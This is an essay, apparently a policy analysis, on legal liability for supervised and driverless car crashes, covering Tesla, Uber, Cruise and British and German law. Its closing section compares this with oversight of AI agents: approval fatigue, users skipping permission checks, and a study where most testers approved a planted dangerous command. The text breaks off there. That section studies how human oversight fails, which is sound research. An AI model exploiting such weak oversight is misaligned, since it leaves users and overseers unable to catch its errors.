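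Tesla argues that nobody can tell which defect the jury relied on, and that it should get a new trial if the evidence was insufficient on even one of them. If the appeals court agrees and finds that the evidence doesn't support the braking claim, which is the weakest, the plaintiffs could lose the whole verdict, including the parts based on better evidence.

### Tesla's arguments on punitive damages

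The $200 million in punitive damages is probably the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its courts have compared the required fault to manslaughter. The plaintiffs won on strict liability, under which a maker can owe compensation for a defective product without having been careless. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that this makes punitive damages especially hard to justify. It also notes that Tesla followed industry standards and had taken steps to reduce misuse, and that the jury found Tesla less at fault than McGee.

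Tesla relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 ruling by a Florida appeals court. That case also arose from a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot. The driver's family argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and monitored drivers with a camera, but the court did not let them seek punitive damages. Federal judges applying state law normally follow the state's appeals courts, so the Eleventh Circuit will need a good reason to reach a different result.

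Bloom reasoned that the *Banner* court apparently had no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other makers had avoided it or that Tesla could have fixed it. In *Benavides* the jury learned of other crashes involving inattentive drivers. Tesla had also recorded McGee's lockouts without seriously restricting the use of Autopilot. Tesla replies that the evidence in the two cases was much the same, because the *Banner* family had gathered its evidence before it asked for punitive damages.

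Tesla also has an argument from the trial itself. The plaintiffs spent many hours accusing Tesla of hiding data from the crash. Bloom ruled that this had no bearing on punitive damages, which must punish the conduct that caused the harm, but the jury had already heard it. Cummings told a reporter afterwards that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of the "cover up". Tesla points out that, before the trial, Bloom had found no bad faith. In October 2025, however, she sanctioned the company for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had said did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Even if Tesla handled the data badly, it did so after the crash, so this could not have caused the harm.

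Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla calculates the cap from its own $42.57 million share, which gives $127.71 million, while the plaintiffs' side has used the whole $129 million, which gives $387 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the lower cap. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than one dollar of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation in this case. The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the losses, or about 1.6 times the total.

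Tesla's supporters say that awards of this size will make carmakers abandon new safety features. This might be true of emergency braking, where a carmaker can't eliminate every false alarm or miss. The argument is much weaker for lockouts, which Tesla could have made longer with a software update. Florida legislators considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems, but it died in committee in March 2026.

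### Cases that Tesla won or settled

Two California juries sided with Tesla in 2023. In the first case, Justine Hsu, a driver in Los Angeles, said Autopilot had steered her car into a kerb on a city street. The jury awarded her nothing, and jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself. In the second, a Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles and hit a tree, killing the driver, Micah Lee, and badly injuring two passengers. Lee had been drinking, and Tesla said nobody could show that Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect, by nine votes to three.

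The two cases relied on different legal theories. Lee's passengers had to convince the jury that the software had malfunctioned and steered the car off the road. The *Benavides* plaintiffs could accept that Autopilot had worked as Tesla designed it, and argue that the design made it too easy for the driver to stop watching. Sympathy for the victims doesn't fully explain why Tesla won one case and lost the other, because Lee's injured passengers were as innocent as Benavides Leon and Angulo.

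Tesla has settled most of the other cases that came close to trial. In 2024 it settled with the family of Walter Huang, who had been playing a phone game when his car hit a concrete barrier. In June 2026 it settled a case about a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). In September it settled the Mendoza case just before a jury trial, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026).

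Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, 31, died when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck at about 70 miles per hour. The truck was parked across the lanes of a California freeway at four in the morning to protect the scene of an earlier crash. His brother Caleb, in the passenger seat, was seriously hurt. The terms of the settlement are confidential, so they can't guide the amounts paid in other cases or show for certain who was at fault.

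### The name "Autopilot"

Before the Mendoza settlement, Judge Vince Chhabria issued a ruling in the case that could help other customers. In May 2025 he dismissed the claim that Tesla had concealed facts but let the family pursue a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation. He considered the name "Autopilot" misleading in itself and held that Musk's public statements could be grounds for a lawsuit. IT之家 attributes the settlement to this ruling. That may be right, but Tesla settled 16 months later, after also losing the *Benavides* trial.

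The two cases show that customers and bystanders need different claims. The Mendoza family could argue that Tesla deceived the man who bought and drove the car. Benavides Leon's family could not bring a misrepresentation claim, so they used the marketing as evidence of what ordinary buyers would expect from the design.

In 2022 California's DMV brought its own case, which did not depend on any crash, accusing Tesla of using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in misleading ways. An administrative law judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, so the company avoided a suspension.

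Tesla did better against a class action. On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* explains that the customers could not prove they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling doesn't mean that the statement was true, but each customer must now sue separately, and few people will hire a lawyer to recover the price of a software package.

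The DMV's approach was more practical for a problem like this, because a regulator can order a company to change a name without finding out who read what. The approach didn't compensate anybody, but a clearer name may help future customers understand that they are supposed to watch the road.

### Who gets prosecuted

In a civil case, a company pays for its employee's carelessness, but an employee convicted of a crime serves the sentence personally. In 2020, prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, with negligent homicide. In July 2023, five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

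Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed amount. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the prosecutor who had reviewed the evidence against the company, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The NTSB's preliminary report had already revealed that Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, so Polk knew some of the worst facts. But the NTSB did not publish its findings that Uber had rarely checked its drivers and had no safety plan until eight months after her announcement.

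The other well-known prosecution was of a Tesla customer, Kevin Aziz Riad. In December 2019 the Tesla he was driving on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, in what was apparently the first felony case in the United States against somebody using a widely sold driver-assistance system. He pleaded no contest and received two years of probation in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

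The supervisor is much easier to prosecute than the company, because prosecutors have to prove a guilty state of mind, such as recklessness or criminal negligence, beyond reasonable doubt. They could show that Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. At a company, one manager might have removed the second operator, another might have set the braking delay, and there might have been nobody responsible for reviewing the driver videos. Each of these failings could look merely careless, even if together they made a fatal crash likely.

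### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, gave this worry a name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the system and the company behind it, by absorbing the blame for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Early accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to instruments and automation that had confused them.

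The idea is that the person took most of the consequences of a case but had little real control. It helps to test these two claims separately.

| Crash | Supervisor | Consequences for the supervisor | Consequences for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Paid safety driver | Guilty plea, three years of probation | Confidential settlement, no charge |
| Key Largo, 2019 | Customer | 67 percent of the fault, confidential settlement | 33 percent of the fault, $242.57 million under appeal |
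| Gardena, 2019 | Customer | No-contest plea, two years of probation | No charge |
| Contra Costa County (Mendoza), 2023 | Customer | Death | Confidential settlement |

The Key Largo case doesn't fit the first claim. Tesla tried to put all the blame on McGee, and the jury assigned him two thirds of it, but the company still faces more than $242 million in damages. Civil liability tends to fall on whoever can pay, and a jury can hold two parties at fault at once. A paid supervisor has even more protection, because the employer normally pays the damages.

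The first claim fits criminal law much better. In Tempe and Gardena, prosecutors charged only the person at the wheel. A confidential settlement also lets the company keep its failings out of a trial, while the supervisor has to answer the charges in open court. In that sense, Vasquez did take blame that would otherwise have fallen more heavily on Uber.

It is harder to say whether Uber's driver had little control. She had a steering wheel and brakes, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. McGee had an unobstructed view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at the speed he was driving. Neither was like a pilot with faulty instruments. But Uber's record of phone violations and Tesla's record of McGee's lockouts had given both companies strong evidence that the person at the wheel might stop watching.

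So Elish's idea only partly applies to these cases. The supervisors deserved blame for looking away and were not simply scapegoats. The unfairness in Tempe was that only the operator was prosecuted, although her employer had made her lapse more likely and more dangerous. In a civil case, a court can assign each party a percentage of the fault. A prosecutor can't do that, but could also charge the company, or consider its failings when deciding how serious a charge to bring against the operator.

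The idea would fit a passenger-seat monitor much better, because a stop button gives so little control. No prosecutor appears to have charged such a monitor yet. Anyone offered the job still has reason to ask what the company will do after a serious crash, because the company's insurance may cover the damages but can't protect the monitor from a criminal conviction.

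## Working out liability for a crash with no human supervisor

After a supervised crash, the injured person's lawyers can usually look for a case against a human who should have been watching, which is often the easiest case to prove. If nobody in the car had that job, the remaining defendants are mostly companies, which can afford to pay damages but can also afford experts to argue that nothing was wrong with the software. German law deals with this by making the car's keeper pay whether or not anything was wrong, and British law by making the insurer pay. Most American states rely on their existing law.

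### Who the injured person can sue

The developer of the driving system is the obvious party to sue, either for a defective product or for carelessness in testing it. The fleet operator may be liable because it decides where the cars run, keeps the sensors clean and should withdraw a car that drives badly. In states such as Florida, the owner may be liable just for owning the car. A remote driver is liable for careless driving, like any other driver. A parts supplier is liable if, for example, its camera failed.

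In Tesla's own robotaxi service, Tesla fills all of these roles except some of the parts supply. Elsewhere, different companies often fill them. Waymo, for example, fits its system to other companies' cars, and in some cities riders book them through Uber. The companies can then blame each other. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, a claimant who doesn't sue one of them may never collect that company's share. A claim against a leasing firm that finances a fleet is usually unlikely to succeed, because a 2005 federal law protects companies that rent or lease out vehicles from liability based only on ownership.

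### Proving a defect

Product liability is the most established way to sue over software. Suppose a driverless car runs a stop sign and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian's lawyers would get the car's logs, hire an expert to work out whether the software failed to detect the sign or detected it but didn't stop the car, and usually point to a design that would have worked better.

This puts pressure on the company that can fix the fault, and one successful case can lead to a correction in every car. It is also the only route described here that examines why the crash happened. But an expert's analysis is expensive, and may be worth paying for in a case about a death but not in one about a broken wrist. It is also hard to say when a mistake by this kind of software amounts to a defect. Every system will sometimes fail, and a company can argue that a car that misses one stop sign in a million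 is well designed.

Courts can make a defect easier to prove. In a 1981 case about a clothes dryer, a Florida appeals court held that a jury may infer a defect when a product malfunctions in normal use. That rule seems to cover a car that drives past a clearly visible stop sign. But if the company replies that a branch hid the sign, the pedestrian probably still needs an expert.

### Holding the computer to a human standard

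Widen and Koopman (2024) propose a simpler test for courts in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*. Under their model statute, a "computer driver" is negligent if it takes less care than is expected of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. An attentive human stops at stop signs, so the pedestrian would need a witness or a video to show negligence, rather than an analysis of the software.

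According to AutoVision News, Koopman told lawmakers that the computer should have the duty of care whenever it is steering, and that manufacturers should be accountable. A computer can't pay damages, so the law also has to name someone to pay them.

Widen and Koopman argue that this needs a statute partly because, in the United States, the states regulate drivers while the federal government regulates equipment. If the law treats whatever replaces the driver as equipment, decisions about who pays could shift from the states to the federal government.

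One objection is that there would still be liability for a much safer car's rare mistakes, but the law already treats people this way. A driver with 30 clean years is still liable for a crash caused by running one red light. A stronger objection is that a human standard may be too low. A computer with sensors all round the car might have seen a child step out from behind a van when no human could have. The words "or exceed" in the proposal don't help the child's family, because a computer that only matches a careful human meets the standard. The family would have to go back to product liability and show that a better system was feasible.

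I would also expect arguments about odd failures.

 

When software brakes for a shadow or mistakes a person for a plastic bag, it is usually easy to say what a careful human would have done, because a careful human wouldn't have made the mistake. A jury may still find it strange to ask. No state appears to have adopted the proposal yet.

### Paying without proof of fault

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. In *Driven to Safety* (2017), the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, argues that a claimant should have to prove only that the harm occurred and that the defendant was responsible for it. Trial lawyers benefit from rules that make claims easier to win, but Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* reaches a similar conclusion. It compares the change to workers' compensation, under which employers pay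 for injuries at work regardless of fault. The article calls that system the most far-reaching reform of injury law ever adopted and says it compensates people more effectively than lawsuits did.

In return for that certainty, workers gave up most of their right to sue their employers and accepted limited payments. Legislators who applied this system to road crashes would have to decide whether pedestrians should accept the same terms, including giving up punitive damages.

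The main objection is that strict liability could burden driverless cars more than the human drivers they replace, who pay only when they are at fault. The IIHS crash rates can be used to check this roughly, assuming that each police-reportable crash costs $20,000 and that human drivers are at fault in half of theirs. At 4.06 crashes per million miles, human drivers would owe about $40,600 per million miles. A fleet with Waymo's rate of 1.28 would owe $25,600 even if it paid for every crash it was in, while a fleet only as safe as human drivers would owe $81,200. On these assumptions, strict liability puts a driverless fleet at a disadvantage only if its crash rate is more than half that of human drivers, which is not obviously a bad rule for a new technology.

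Even under strict liability, people can dispute who caused a crash. If a drunk driver hits a stopped robotaxi, few people would want the robotaxi company to pay, so the law needs a way to divide the cost when another driver is involved.

### How American states have chosen

State laws often name an operator for a driverless car, but mainly so that the police know whom to hold responsible for a traffic offence. The 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, solely for judging compliance with traffic and vehicle laws. If a Tesla robotaxi runs a stop sign in Austin and hits a pedestrian, the law treats Tesla as the operator for the traffic offence, but it doesn't settle whether Tesla owes the pedestrian anything. The data that Texas requires the cars to record may help a claimant as much as any rule about operators.

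Florida's traffic code treats the driving system as the operator. That avoids blaming a passenger, but software can't pay damages, so the injured person still needs a legal basis for collecting from a company. California's vehicle code defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if no one is there, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". Read very literally, that might include a rider who taps a button to start the trip, although a court would be much more likely to treat the company as the operator.

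California nearly adopted clearer rules. Draft regulations would have made manufacturers liable when their technology was at fault in a test car's collision, and would have divided fault between driver and manufacturer in commercial cars based on the level of automation. The state's DMV deleted both provisions in November 2017. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the department reasoned that existing law had "well-established principles" for determining fault.

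The DMV's position was reasonable, since a motor vehicle department is an odd body to rewrite injury law. The test-car clause also applied only once the technology had been found at fault, so claimants would still have had to prove that. Its main benefit would have been to settle who pays, which matters most when several companies are involved with the same car. Michigan did pass a law on this for certain robotaxi networks run by carmakers. It makes the manufacturer assume liability when the driving system is at fault, subject to the state's no-fault insurance system.

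### Britain's insurers and Germany's keepers

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence or a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If the owner skipped a safety-critical software update, the insurer still pays an injured pedestrian but may be able to claim the money back from the owner.

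That rule covers only vehicles with the right legal status, which most trial cars lack. For other vehicles, the claimant has to prove the driver's negligence in the ordinary way (Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan, *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*, 2019).

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or developer, which must answer to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The regulator can fine it or suspend its authorisation, and withholding safety information can be a crime. The *user-in-charge*, the person who must be ready to take over on request, is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, such as when it runs a red light. The immunity doesn't cover duties such as insuring the car, and it ends if the person fails to take over within the allowed period after a request.

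This immunity applies to criminal charges and doesn't settle who compensates the pedestrian. It deals with much of the unfairness in the Tempe and Gardena prosecutions, although neither car would have qualified for it. France has gone further and can hold a manufacturer criminally responsible if its fault leads to an injury while the system is driving. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) compares the British and French models with Singapore's, and attributes the difficulty of assigning criminal blame to the characteristics of modern AI.

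Germany needed less new law, because the *keeper* of a car has long been strictly liable for injuries caused by its operation. The keeper is whoever uses the car on their own account and controls that use, usually the owner. The main defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, which doesn't include a software error. Germany raised the maximum liability for injuries caused by an automated or autonomous driving function from €5 million to €10 million per accident. The keeper of an autonomous vehicle must also insure its technical supervisor.

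Under both systems, the pedestrian gets paid first and companies argue about the software afterwards. An insurer is much better placed than the pedestrian to do this, since it can hire experts and may have many similar claims. But if insurers find it too expensive to pursue manufacturers, the cost stays in motorists' premiums, and the company that wrote the software has less reason to improve it.

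### One crash in Florida, Britain and Germany

Suppose a car runs a stop sign and hits a pedestrian on a crossing, causing $1 million in losses. The pedestrian did nothing wrong. In the supervised versions, the person at the wheel was looking at a phone. In the unsupervised version, the car is a company's robotaxi, and in Britain it has the legal status that the 2018 Act requires.

| Place | Customer supervising | Employee supervising | Nobody supervising |
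|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Customer and maker each pay their share; the maker pays only on proof of a defect or its own carelessness | Company pays $1 million on proof that the employee was careless | Company pays $1 million, but the pedestrian must prove a defect or the company's carelessness |
| Britain | Customer's insurer pays $1 million on proof of careless driving | Company's insurer pays $1 million on the same proof | Insurer pays $1 million on proof that the car caused the crash while driving itself |
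| Germany | Keeper's insurer pays $1 million on proof that the car's operation caused the injury | The same | The same |

In Florida, a crash with a customer at the wheel could be the worst for the pedestrian. If a jury split the fault as in *Benavides*, the maker would owe $330,000 and the customer $670,000, and the customer may have no insurance for injuries to others. If the pedestrian couldn't prove a defect, the maker would owe nothing. With an employee at the wheel, the phone log would probably be enough for the pedestrian to collect the whole amount from the company.

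Without the employee, there is no phone log, so the pedestrian has to build a case about the software. The car ran the stop sign, which is strong evidence that something went wrong, and the company would probably rather settle than hand over its engineering records. Florida requires robotaxis on a ride network to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance. The pedestrian would probably still collect, though perhaps later and for less than $1 million.

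In Britain the pedestrian can usually recover full compensation in all three cases, because drivers must carry unlimited cover for injuries to others. Removing the supervisor makes the claim easier, since the pedestrian no longer has to prove carelessness. In Germany, removing the supervisor makes almost no difference. If the customer doesn't own the car, the pedestrian can also sue the driver. German law presumes the driver was at fault unless they prove otherwise.

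Florida's rules therefore give a company a reason to put the customer in charge and, to a lesser extent, a reason to leave the seat empty. German law gives it neither reason, at least for the pedestrian's claim.

### When a remote driver takes over

If a remote driver steers a stuck robotaxi into a pedestrian, the case again involves a human driver. The company is vicariously liable if its employee was careless, and the claimant can argue about the driving without a software expert. Tesla's remote-driver crashes so far have involved objects such as a fence and a tree stump, but the same analysis would apply.

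The first task is to find out who was driving. Motorhead found that the standard fields in Tesla's crash reports can hide that a remote driver was in control. A lawyer who read only those fields might prepare a case about defective software when the better case was about a careless remote driver. The lawyer could correct this mistake by reading the written descriptions and the car's logs.

The remote driver may also have driven reasonably with poor equipment. If a video delay hid the pedestrian, the better claim is against the company for having someone drive with that equipment. When the company employs the driver and built the video link, it pays whether the driver or the equipment was at fault. If it hired the driver through a contractor, the two companies could spend a long time disputing how much each owes.

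Liability is even harder to assign when the software hands control to a human just before a crash, such as one second before hitting a pedestrian. Widen and Koopman, in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, propose four legal modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and rules for when responsibility moves from the computer to the human. Their model statute includes a period after the handover in which the human can't be at fault as a matter of law. They designed this mainly for people inside the car, and worried that companies could otherwise use the human's share of the blame to protect themselves broadly from liability. The rule would suit a remote driver at least as well, because that person has the added task of understanding the scene through cameras.

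British law has a gap when a remote driver takes over a car. The 2018 Act's automatic payment applies only while nobody is controlling the car, so a pedestrian hit seconds after the takeover may have to prove negligence. In Germany, the car's keeper would pay whether the software or the remote driver was in control. The remote driver, unlike the software, could also be prosecuted, so this is another job where a person may be blamed for a situation that began before they took over.

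### A Cybercab with a private owner

Private ownership complicates the question because the owner can't drive the car. Levin reports in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that Cybercabs would be the first self-driving vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals sold to the public. They can drive themselves only in parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, so those states' courts will probably see the first claims.

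Muller (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab* that the initial sales agreements require owners to get their own insurance, and that it is unclear how liability would be divided between Tesla and the owner. Under the same agreements, Tesla appears to be the party in control. Owners can't sell the car without Tesla's permission, with a penalty of at least $50,000 if they do, and generally can't lend it unless they ride along. Tesla decides where the car may go and can disable it remotely.

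An injured pedestrian's lawyers would use all of this to argue that Tesla was operating the car. Texas law helps them a little because it focuses on who owns the driving system, and someone who pays a monthly subscription for software probably doesn't own it. Tesla's best reply would be to find fault with the car's owner. EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026) lists cleaning among the owner's expenses. If a dirty camera contributed to the crash, Tesla could say the owner should have cleaned it, and the pedestrian could answer that the car's software should have prevented it from driving.

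In Florida, car owners must pay for the negligence of people they let drive. No court seems to have decided whether software counts as such a person. If it does, the owner could be liable for a mistake they had no way to prevent. If not, the pedestrian has to prove a case against Tesla.

The owner's insurance may cover only a small part of the pedestrian's losses. Texas requires only $30,000 of coverage for one injured person, which is 3 percent of the losses in the example, and Florida's requirement for robotaxis on a ride network would not apply to a car used only privately. The specialist insurer Roamly has announced a policy for Cybercabs that uses Tesla's vehicle data (Scott, 2026, *Roamly Targets Tesla*). That should help owners who can't get insurance elsewhere, but the policy limit matters more to the pedestrian. A sensible rule would make the company that controls the software pay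 first, or at least require much higher coverage than for an ordinary car.

### What makers promise and what their terms say

Some carmakers have offered to accept liability. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive promised the company would take full responsibility whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz has said it would accept responsibility while its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, is driving, if the customer uses it properly. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD offered to cover losses in China caused by its automatic parking system.

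These promises are narrower than they sound. Volvo made its promise before it had such a car to sell, Drive Pilot works only in limited conditions, and parking accidents are cheap. A pedestrian also may not be able to enforce a statement made to the press. Still, a written promise to pay injured people first would remove most of the uncertainty about the Cybercab.

Tesla has made no comparable promise for privately owned cars. In 2016 Musk suggested that the owner's insurance should pay for crashes by self-driving Teslas unless the fault was inherent in the design. For supervised Full Self-Driving, Tesla's subscription terms make the customer "always responsible for the safe operation of the vehicle" and limit reimbursement in a dispute to one monthly payment.

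Riders face similar terms. Tesla's *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service*, which cover rides with a safety driver, limit its total liability to the fare or $100, whichever is greater. The June 2025 terms for the Austin service, quoted in Slashdot's *Tesla Begins Driverless Robotaxi Service in Austin, Texas*, set the same limit. Neither set of terms can bind a pedestrian who never agreed to them, and both apply only as far as the law permits. American courts have long been reluctant to let transport companies escape liability for injuring their passengers, so they may well refuse to enforce the cap in a serious case. German law forbids such limits on the keeper's liability to paying passengers.

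The arbitration clause in the supervised-ride terms is more likely to matter. Riders who don't opt out by letter within 30 days agree to take disputes to a single arbitrator, with no jury and no group claims. An injured rider might still receive fair compensation, but the public would learn less about the crash.

### The Cruise crash and its consequences

In the best-known driverless injury case, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian on 2 October 2023 and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath.

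Cruise could have been held liable for the dragging under either product liability or the computer-driver approach. Product liability would have applied because the software had made an identifiable mistake, which Cruise later corrected through a recall of 950 cars. The computer-driver approach would have applied because a careful human who had just hit a person would have stayed where they were. It would have been harder to hold Cruise liable for the original impact, but the driver who caused it had gone, which left Cruise as the only party able to pay. Cruise settled with the pedestrian, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million, so no court decided what standard a driverless car has to meet.

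Cruise faced much more serious consequences for how it reported the crash. California's DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned in November. It later paid $112,500 to settle with the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to NHTSA that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

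Those penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small compared with the settlement and tiny compared with the loss of the business. In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber. In San Francisco there was no driver to charge, and the company was punished for making a false report to the government rather than for how its car drove.

Few other cases offer guidance, partly because there have been few claims. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re counted two injury claims and nine property claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles, compared with about 26 and 78 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in that result, although it fits the IIHS findings. Some claims will be unusual. In 2025 a San Francisco cyclist sued Waymo after a passenger opened the door of a stopped robotaxi in her path. The robotaxi had no driver to warn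 the passenger to look first, as a taxi driver might have done.

### How insurers are adapting

Insurers have had to rethink policies that assume a driver. Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Happens to Auto Insurance When There Are No Drivers?* points out that commercial motor insurers set prices by driving behaviour and assign liability to whoever was driving. For a driverless fleet, the useful information is the software version, the roads and the crash record, and the company holds most of it.

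State law usually sets a minimum amount of liability cover. Smith (2026), in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, counts 38 states with specific rules on liability cover for operating or testing these vehicles. Many of those states accept self-insurance, deposits or bonds instead of a policy, which matters little to an injured pedestrian as long as the money is there. California's $5 million minimum is five times the damages in the example, but less than the reported Cruise settlement.

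An insurer may pay a claim and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or operator. The Zebra's *Insuring the In-Between* reports that these disputes increasingly resemble product liability cases, which makes them slower and more expensive. Insuring the companies together gives them less reason to fight over whose policy applies. In March 2026 the broker Marsh and the insurer Apollo launched a programme for driverless vehicles on Uber's platform that puts developers, fleet operators and manufacturers under a single master policy, according to *Uber gets dedicated AV insurance as driverless ambitions scale* (Araullo, 2026). Even under a shared policy, the pedestrian in Florida still has to show that one of the companies was legally responsible.

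## Supervising an AI agent released to the public

An AI agent that writes code, fills in web forms or pays invoices will sometimes make a mistake that an attentive person would have caught. Its developer has to decide, as Tesla and Waymo did, whether somebody should watch it and what that person should be able to do. Much of what was learned from self-driving trials applies to agents, especially that people tend to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. But unlike a moving car, an agent can usually wait for an answer, so some kinds of supervision that wouldn't work on the road are practical here.

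### Which driving role each kind of oversight resembles

Suppose a small company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. It could supervise the agent in several ways.

| How the company oversees the agent | Closest driving role | Main difference from driving |
|---|---|---|
| An employee approves each payment | Remote assistant answering a car's request | The agent can wait all weekend for the answer |
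| An employee watches the agent work and can interrupt it | Customer at the wheel, or a monitor with a stop button | The agent may work faster than anyone can read |
| Software checks each payment and blocks suspicious ones | Automatic emergency braking | A false alarm causes a delay, not a rear-end collision |
| An employee reviews the payments the next day | Manager watching recordings of a safety driver | The employee may still be able to reverse a payment |
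| Nobody checks | Empty car | Nobody may notice a mistake |

A supervisor can approve an AI agent's actions one at a time, which has no real equivalent in driving. An agent can hold a payment until Monday, but a car at 30 miles per hour can't pause while somebody thinks about a cyclist. Stopping is also usually safer for an agent than for a car, since an unpaid invoice can wait but a stopped car may block a traffic lane. However, an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new system could leave both copies unusable.

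People can also undo many of an agent's mistakes. Programmers keep old versions of their files, so a bad edit may take ten minutes to fix. But nobody can unsend an email or take back a password an agent has published, and a payment to a fraudster often can't be recovered. It therefore makes sense to set the level of supervision for each action, with a person approving the few that are irreversible.

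Supervision gets harder as one person runs more agents. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four coding sessions in parallel and checking in when necessary. Someone running dozens, much like Waymo's remote human agents, can answer requests but can't keep watch.

AI agents and self-driving cars also put different people at risk. When a coding agent deletes a file, the loss usually falls on the user who chose to run it, which is more like driving on one's own farm than on a public street. Other people are at risk once the agent can send messages, spend money or reach their computers, so a trial most needs to control those abilities.

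No public body licenses trials of AI agents as California does for self-driving cars, so anyone can start one without permission. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### How carefully users check what they approve

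The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. For a long time, Claude Code asked by default for approval before each command or change. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to the requests.

Users approve 97 percent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands are harmless and should be approved. When Claude Code presents plans for whole tasks, users reject 39 percent of them. They may be objecting to the approach rather than to any danger, but they are evidently reading the plans.

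Many Claude Code users switch off its approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks, and 62 percent of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. About half of command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and some of those rules approve practically anything.

Experience makes people more willing to approve everything automatically. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20 percent of the time, and that the figure was over 40 percent by 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported.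 They had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

That might be a good use of their attention, or it might be overconfidence like that of Google's commuters in 2012. Usage data can't show which, because it doesn't record the times users should have interrupted the agent but didn't.

In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

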